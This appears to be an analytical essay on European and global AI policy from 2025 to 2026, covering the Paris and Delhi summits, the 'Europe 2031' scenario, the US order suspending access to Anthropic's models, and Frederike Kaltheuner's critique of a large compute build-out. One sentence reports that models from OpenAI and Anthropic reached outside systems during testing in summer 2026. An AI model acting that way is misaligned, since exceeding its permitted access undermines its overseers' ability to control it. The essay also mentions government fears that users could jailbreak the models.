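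In the summit's short declaration, the signatories agreed to launch a platform and incubator for public interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, but made no substantial commitments on the environment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported that more than 60 governments signed, including China's.

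Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that the most powerful systems would be built in the United States. An official who took part in the talks told the *Financial Times* that the declaration's language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and covered national security too little, but a person close to the government called the wording "too restrictive". John Tasioulas suggests in *The Paris AI Summit*, published by the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, that Britain wanted to align itself with Washington and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU's.

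Kaltheuner's only known press comment on the summit appears in the same *Financial Times* story, reproduced in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. The newspaper paraphrased her as saying that after DeepSeek, Europeans had briefly thought they had a chance to compete in AI. The line that follows, that Vance "just dumped water all over that", is from Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute. Kaltheuner's comment fits the January newsletter, but it is not about the declaration or the refusal to sign it.

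The newsletter shows more clearly how Kaltheuner and Saari's view developed. On 6 February they asked in a headline whether the summit would "live up to its public interest vision", in an issue that also covered the French AI industry and defence. Their title on 21 February, after the summit, was "The week when decades happened". The summary in the EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor refers to "transatlantic ruptures" and "AI investment spectacles", and describes Europe as being at a crossroads over governance.

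Kak and West, who attended as delegates, set out the AI Now Institute's position in a statement. They strongly supported France's effort to build a decentralised and open public interest AI ecosystem, but expected it to fail unless governments also confronted a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants".

Kak and West also objected to how the summit handled labour, climate and military AI. Most labour proposals were about retraining, whereas they wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether employers use AI at all, and a share of any gains. Speakers presented AI as a tool for sustainability and passed over the energy and resources it consumes. Military AI had a prominent place on the agenda, which Kak and West took as a sign that the logic of the AI race had taken over.

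The political shift continued after the summit. In *The EU AI Policy Pivot* (2025), Saari and the political scientist Daniel Mügge, writing without Kaltheuner, asked whether the EU was adapting or capitulating. Eleven months earlier, the EU had boasted of its regulatory power and had been preparing a directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission then dropped that directive, and Britain removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI testing institute, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*.

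### Safety researchers' complaint about Paris

People who had valued Bletchley were at least as disappointed. Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the organisers had cut risk out rather than just playing it down. Researchers met in hotels around the city to present work on security threats and company safety frameworks, and discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. Speakers at the opening dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, also saw a turn towards "winning the AI race", but warned in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* against concluding that safety concerns were obsolete.

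Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that the Paris summit muted discussion of both current and future harms, and like AI Now, he blamed the AI race. He feared that competing countries would cut corners on safety until someone lost control of a very capable system, while Kak and West feared that the race would lead governments to give public money and political favour to a few companies. The race can lead to both outcomes, and a government that slowed down could reduce both risks.

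Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kak disagree about what to do next. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted a separate, narrow process for severe risks, led by the British and American testing institutes in cooperation with the companies. He thought that adding inclusion and social harms would weaken the whole effort, and that only a narrow agenda could win American support. Kak had complained at Bletchley about nearly the same arrangement, in which officials and executives decide what counts as safety with almost no one else involved. His proposal is more realistic about Washington, but her position deals better with the conflict of interest, since a testing institute that depends on companies for access to their models may be slow to offend them.

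Kaltheuner and Saari also disagree with Ó hÉigeartaigh about how far to believe the industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it reckless to ignore the possibility that companies will build systems that outperform people at nearly all cognitive work. Kaltheuner and Saari treated this ambition mainly as a way to justify spending. The pace of progress since then supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, but it also makes the question of who owns the systems more urgent.

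### Delhi and the language of sovereignty

India hosted the fourth summit from 16 to 21 February 2026, with representatives of more than 100 countries (Mishra, 2026, *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*). AI Now prepared for it with its partners Aapti Institute and The Maybe. In a launch essay published in January, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) asked whether campaigners should attend such summits at all. They argued that voluntary commitments like those made in Seoul can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before, and that the commitments cover only "a narrow band of future-looking risks".

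The incidents of summer 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during testing, weaken the second of these objections because they showed that the most advanced models already posed risks. They support the first because the Commission could demand answers from both companies under the AI Act, a power that no summit pledge gives it. AI Now remains critical of voluntary promises. In October, a draft pledge on AI for the COP31 climate conference let signatories choose their own steps. "We can't trust them to grade their own homework," said Alli Finn of AI Now, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*.

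In the launch essay, Deshmukh and colleagues are also sceptical of India's offer of a "third way" between the American and Chinese models. India promotes public digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange that private companies can build on. Its payments system is open to many apps, but Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe dominate it. Deshmukh and colleagues expected something similar in AI, where Indian start-ups might become "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech companies". Kaltheuner and Saari made a similar point about the Swedish start-up Lovable four months later. The comparison with payments is limited, however, because India controls its payments system and can change the rules, while neither India nor Sweden controls the models that its start-ups rent.

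Twelve short pieces followed between 3 and 12 February, most of them about a word that the summit's organisers and guests liked to use. The AI Now Institute's *Introducing the Series* shows that outside contributors wrote them. The policy researcher Chinasa T. Okolo wrote about "multilateralism", Whittaker about "open source" and the writer Naomi Klein about "climate". Kaltheuner did not write any of the pieces.

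In *Sovereignty* (2026), Rafael Grohmann, a media scholar at the University of Toronto, says that large technology companies have learned to sell the idea of sovereignty back to governments. A company builds a data centre in a country and tells the government that the country is now sovereign, although the company still owns the building and the servers. Kaltheuner and Saari made a similar point about SAP's "sovereign" service on Microsoft's cloud.

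Grohmann's remedy is quite different from anything in their work on Europe. He wants "popular digital sovereignty", in which communities run their own technology, with or without the state's help. His main example is Brazil's Homeless Workers Movement, which teaches programming in poor suburbs and runs a service through which people can hire its members as builders and cleaners. He also points to CoopCycle, a federation of European delivery cooperatives that share one app and its costs. These projects show that people can own an application together, but not how a community could pay for the chips behind a large model. Grohmann asks critics to treat them as prototypes rather than finished products.

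The summit "promised welfare for all and delivered a wave of investment announcements", according to BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*. That month India also signed the US-led Pax Silica declaration, which Sumedha Deshmukh and Mila Samdub of the AI Now Institute cite in their post-summit essay, *Beyond Impact Lingo* (2026). Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) describes the difficulty as shared by all "middle powers", states that want more independence in AI but do not control the supply of advanced chips.

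## The dispute over "Europe 2031" and access to frontier models

In June 2026, a group of eight researchers, think-tank staff and investors published *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario with a far more drastic answer to Europe's dependence than any summit had produced. It follows a young European Commission official and her friend, an entrepreneur who has moved to Silicon Valley. The story starts with real events from January 2025 and turns into fiction in mid-2026. Its format comes from *AI 2027*, an American scenario about runaway AI progress. Europe 2031 (2026) describes the story as plausible rather than as a prediction.

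"Europe 2031" describes a scenario in which criminals use a powerful open-weight model for a wave of ransomware in 2027, and the United States and China respond by banning open frontier models. In 2029 computing power runs short and the US government rations it by country. Most of Europe is placed in the second tier, and American cloud companies halve its allocation. By 2031 foreign firms have bought much of European industry, and the White House is moving to take control of the Dutch company ASML.

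The five recommendations on the Europe 2031 website follow from the idea that leverage "comes from being indispensable". Europe should build tens of gigawatts of AI data centres, partly with American companies, on terms that keep them under European jurisdiction and guarantee access to frontier models. The Netherlands, Germany and France should form a bargaining coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which each hold something the AI industry needs. The other three are a push into robotics and industrial AI, a positive vision of AI to win over voters, and Danish-style labour rules, which make it easier to dismiss workers but support their incomes and retrain them.

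The central idea was about a year old. RAND Europe (2025) had already urged the Commission to pursue "strategic indispensability" and to set its computing targets as a share of the world total.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, within days of the scenario's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models: Mythos 5, which was available only to selected customers, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*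 (2026).

The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got Mythos back in late June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), and some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch".

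The order proved that Washington can cut off access overnight, which the scenario had projected for 2029. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario, in which Washington rations scarce computing power to favour its own economy, because the stated reason in June was security and American customers lost access too. Maximilian Negele, one of the eight, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* that the restriction came sooner than he expected and in a different form. He said he suspected that officials also wanted to teach Anthropic a lesson. The order applied to people rather than places, so data centres in Europe would have helped only if Europe could have used them as leverage in negotiations.

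### What 55 gigawatts would take

Kaltheuner replied that summer in a long essay on her Substack, *frederike*. She thanked Saari and others for their help but signed it alone. She shares the group's sense of urgency and its frustration with EU policy, but objects that the scenario dramatises the consequences of doing too little and leaves out the risk of spending billions on false assumptions. She writes that in closed-door meetings the aim had shifted within weeks from sovereignty to access to proprietary frontier models at any price. Her account is the only source for this, but it explains why she answered a work of fiction at such length.

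She first criticises the size of the plan. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the world's AI data centres at about 370 gigawatts (GW) in 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026, and assumes that an ambitious Europe would aim for 15% of that, or about 55 GW. Europe should have about 2 GW by the end of 2026. Running 55 GW of data centres at full load for a year (8,760 hours) would use about 482 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity.

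Kaltheuner writes that this exceeds Germany's entire electricity consumption in 2024. At full capacity, the data centres would use more than Germany's grid load that year, which was roughly 465 TWh, but less than its gross consumption, which was above 500 TWh and includes what power stations and factories generate for their own use. Data centres rarely run at full capacity, and at 80% the total falls to 385 TWh. The comparison is still fair as an order of magnitude.

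However, she leaves out the same forecast's estimate that Europe would reach almost 21 GW by 2031 without any new policy. The target therefore adds about 34 GW, or 298 TWh a year. Europe would have to power all 55 GW, but the proposal accounts for only about three-fifths of that. The 21 GW is uncertain because it includes announced projects that investors may never build.

Chips are scarce, so each gigawatt built in Europe means one fewer built elsewhere. Kaltheuner expects hyperscalers to demand tax breaks, looser environmental rules and guaranteed electricity before they build in Europe, where power is expensive and grids are crowded. Negele answers that investors will put money into data centres anyway, and that Europe only needs to make building easier to attract more of it. The 21 GW already on the way gives his argument some support. But he also said the group does not recommend spending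 public funds on compute, although its first recommendation calls for "public and private capital" on a scale unknown in peacetime and names data centres as one of the uses.

She also points out that Europe would compete for chips with the countries it wants as allies. The forecast suggests this is a minor problem, since nearly all of Europe's gain comes from the United States, whose share falls by about nine percentage points. The bigger difficulty is that the US government would have to let about 33 GW (nine per cent of 370 GW) go abroad during a shortage in which Juijn and colleagues expect it to put its own users first.

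### Five premises

Kaltheuner argues that even if Europe could build all this, the plan makes sense only if five things are true. The first is that AI will spread through the whole economy in years rather than decades. She challenges this by citing Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who hold that AI is a "normal technology" and that even transformative inventions spread slowly, because organisations take time to change. She told Negele that she leans towards their view.

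The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with her view if "normal" also means that AI's abilities will improve slowly. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. These results are weaker evidence about diffusion, because a proof needs no factory, licence or retrained staff, and a computer can often check it. A hospital that wants to use AI faces all of those obstacles.

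The second premise she questions is that the leading models will stay well ahead. She cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that other models were one to two years behind the frontier in 2023–24, but only three to four months behind by mid-2026. In the scenario, the lead lasts because AI speeds up its own development. She calls this a bet that the trend will break. So far it has not broken, and in December the best open-weight models were still only some months behind the best released models. But OpenAI produced its October mathematics results with a model it had not released. The gap between the leading labs' own models and those anyone can download is therefore wider than comparisons of public models suggest.

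The lead also matters more in the story because both superpowers ban open frontier models. Kaltheuner doubts that Beijing would give up its best competitive tool, and notes that nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded. Negele said in July that China had begun to restrict some open models, which he counted as a partial vindication. The export controls that China proposed in October support her view more than his. They cover 23 AI technologies but exempt those already released as open source, and they simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Beijing can still refuse a licence, however, so Europe would depend on its goodwill for new Chinese models.

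The third premise is that frontier models will make their owners rich. Kaltheuner thinks models may commoditise instead, either because several labs sell near-identical ones or because open-weight models become good enough. Prices would then fall towards the cost of computing, and the profits would go to chipmakers and hyperscalers. The labs might avoid this by selling "digital workers" that become so embedded in a customer's business that removing them costs too much. She argues that the proposed bargain is bad for Europe in either case, because Europe would give up a lot for something that becomes cheap or tie itself to products it cannot stop using.

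The labs' results for the third quarter of 2026 support parts of both views. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). OpenAI took in about $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Customers are willing to pay for frontier models even though cheaper ones exist. Much of the money goes to data centre owners, as Kaltheuner would expect, although heavy losses are also normal for companies growing this fast.

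She adds that profits enrich shareholders rather than whole countries, and that the recommendations mention neither taxation nor redistribution. This is a little unfair, because the recommendations do call for income support for displaced workers and a fair distribution of the gains, though they don't explain who would pay.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, that users gain more from frontier models than they pay for them. If a frontier model saves a company €100,000 a year and costs €60,000, while an older one saves €80,000 and costs €10,000, the company keeps €40,000 with the frontier model and €70,000 with the older one. These figures are invented, and for some tasks the frontier model would leave the company better off. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark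 score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company that waits four months pays less than half as much for the same performance. This strengthens Kaltheuner's case for models that are good enough, but weakens her warning that AI is artificially cheap and that users will pay more once the subsidies end.

In cybersecurity, though, a few months can decide the outcome. In the scenario's ransomware wave, organisations that had switched to European providers defend themselves with older models than their attackers have, and end up paying the ransoms. Kaltheuner's essay does not address this case. The risk of such attacks is a good reason to seek early access for hospitals, banks and power grids, but that would take far less than 55 GW.

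Her last premise is that Europe can still win in robotics and industrial AI. Amazon already has more than a million industrial robots and gives robotics start-ups credits for its cloud, so European firms might end up running on a competitor's infrastructure. Juijn and colleagues do propose some protection, such as screening foreign investment in European manufacturers and opening industrial data to domestic developers.

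Kaltheuner says all five premises have to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be only 17%. But they are connected, since a lasting lead would also make frontier models more valuable to the labs and their users, so the chance would be higher. Not every part of the plan needs all five premises, either. For example, data centres could be useful to Europe even if it never builds a successful robot.

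### Can Europe hold Washington to a guarantee?

Even if every premise held, Europe's economy would run on American models, largely in data centres owned by American companies, and rely on a promise that Washington would not cut it off. Kaltheuner finds the best objection in the scenario itself, where Washington halves Europe's computing power in 2029 because there is not enough for everyone. Washington would face the same choice if it had signed a guarantee, which would be hardest to keep when Europe needed it. She also reminded Negele that trade in energy was supposed to make conflict with Russia too expensive.

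Negele argues that hosting computing would give Europe leverage beyond the promise itself, because Washington would lose something by breaking the deal. He separates competitiveness, the value that a country creates on its own soil, from sovereignty, which he defines as whether "somebody else can pull the rug from under you". At present only the Americans can do that, but if much of the world's computing were in Europe, Europe could shut it down in return. His co-author Daan Juijn applied the same logic to the AI Act in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. American companies obey the Act because they want European customers, he said, and once computing is scarce they will have little reason to keep serving them.

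This is the best argument for the build-out, and Kaltheuner's essay dismisses it too quickly as "very optimistic". How well a threat to switch off the data centres would work depends on who uses them. A shutdown would hurt Europe first if they mostly serve European factories and hospitals. If they mostly serve Americans, Europe has more leverage but less computing for its own economy. The American owners would lose revenue in both cases and might lobby Washington to back down, although the June order shows that a government can override one of its most valuable companies when it is worried about security.

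Negele also argues that computing power stays important if models commoditise, because it determines how much a country can use them. Kaltheuner replies that commoditisation would make data centres the most profitable part of the industry, so it would matter even more that American companies own them. Negele had said earlier in the debate that anyone may build data centres and that Europe needs its own hyperscalers but has none now. His point about computing power holds up well in a crisis, because the chips could run open-weight models after a cut-off, provided Europe had legal and physical control of the data centres.

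Kaltheuner and Negele both think that EU policy has been too timid, that dependence on a few American firms is dangerous and that governments should plan for several futures. Negele said he fears a world in which "a few tech oligarchs" own the capital and the computing, and that the group left the distribution of wealth out of "Europe 2031" to keep the story simple. He was also open to Europe shaping the market more actively. But he would start with general economic reforms, such as more venture capital, easier hiring of senior engineers and a single set of company rules across the EU, and let companies decide where to compete.

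Kaltheuner is more worried about the politics of emergency. Special economic zones, fast permits and looser labour rules give more power to governments and companies, and she thinks a frightened public would accept them without knowing how uncertain the forecasts are. If the bet failed, voters would trust democratic institutions even less. Policymakers have compared the situation to Covid-19, as have Juijn and colleagues, but she rejects the comparison because forecasts about AI also rest on disputed assumptions about economics and geopolitics. The comparison is better than she allows in one respect, since in both cases waiting for certainty is also a decision with drawbacks.

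### Shaping the market instead

Kaltheuner wants Europe to be just as radical in reducing its dependence. She looks for measures that would help whether AI progress speeds up or the market crashes, a risk that several central banks have warned about. She told Negele that commoditisation would suit Europe better than a single dominant lab, so the EU should make it easier for customers to switch. Large buyers could insist on portability, the right to take their data and systems to another supplier. Interoperability rules, which make products from different companies work together, should be in place before customers are locked in. Competition authorities could also treat bundling models with cloud services as tying, or making customers buy one product to get another.

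Public procurement could solve what Kaltheuner and Saari call the chicken-and-egg problem of European clouds, which need customers before they can justify better hardware. If a server breaks even at 40% use but has customers for only 20% of its capacity, the provider would break even if a government bought another 20%. The government would still need a model good enough for the job, and Kaltheuner says she does not want to force public bodies to use inferior technology.

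Her most far-reaching idea is to limit vertical integration. She asks whether the same companies should be allowed to run clouds, sell models and compete in applications, and says this makes no sense to her. Such a limit would address Lovable's problem that its suppliers can enter its market. But it could also restrict Mistral, which makes models and is building its own data centres, unless it applied only to companies above a certain size. Kaltheuner does not say where she would set the limit, or how Europe would respond if the US government retaliated on behalf of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

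She says Europe could train smaller models from scratch or adapt open-weight models that are already close to the frontier, but she doesn't choose between the two. Most of her measures would cost far less than 55 GW of data centres and be easier to reverse. However, they would work slowly, and none would have restored access to Fable in June.

According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*, the Commission has since moved away from building its own top models and towards industrial uses of AI, and its plans for sovereign clouds could still include American companies. This resembles the scenario's fourth recommendation, but without the leverage that was supposed to protect European industry. Kaltheuner and Saari planned to discuss Europe's strategic choices in the third article of their series. Kaltheuner said in July that they were still writing it, and it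 does not appear to have come out since.
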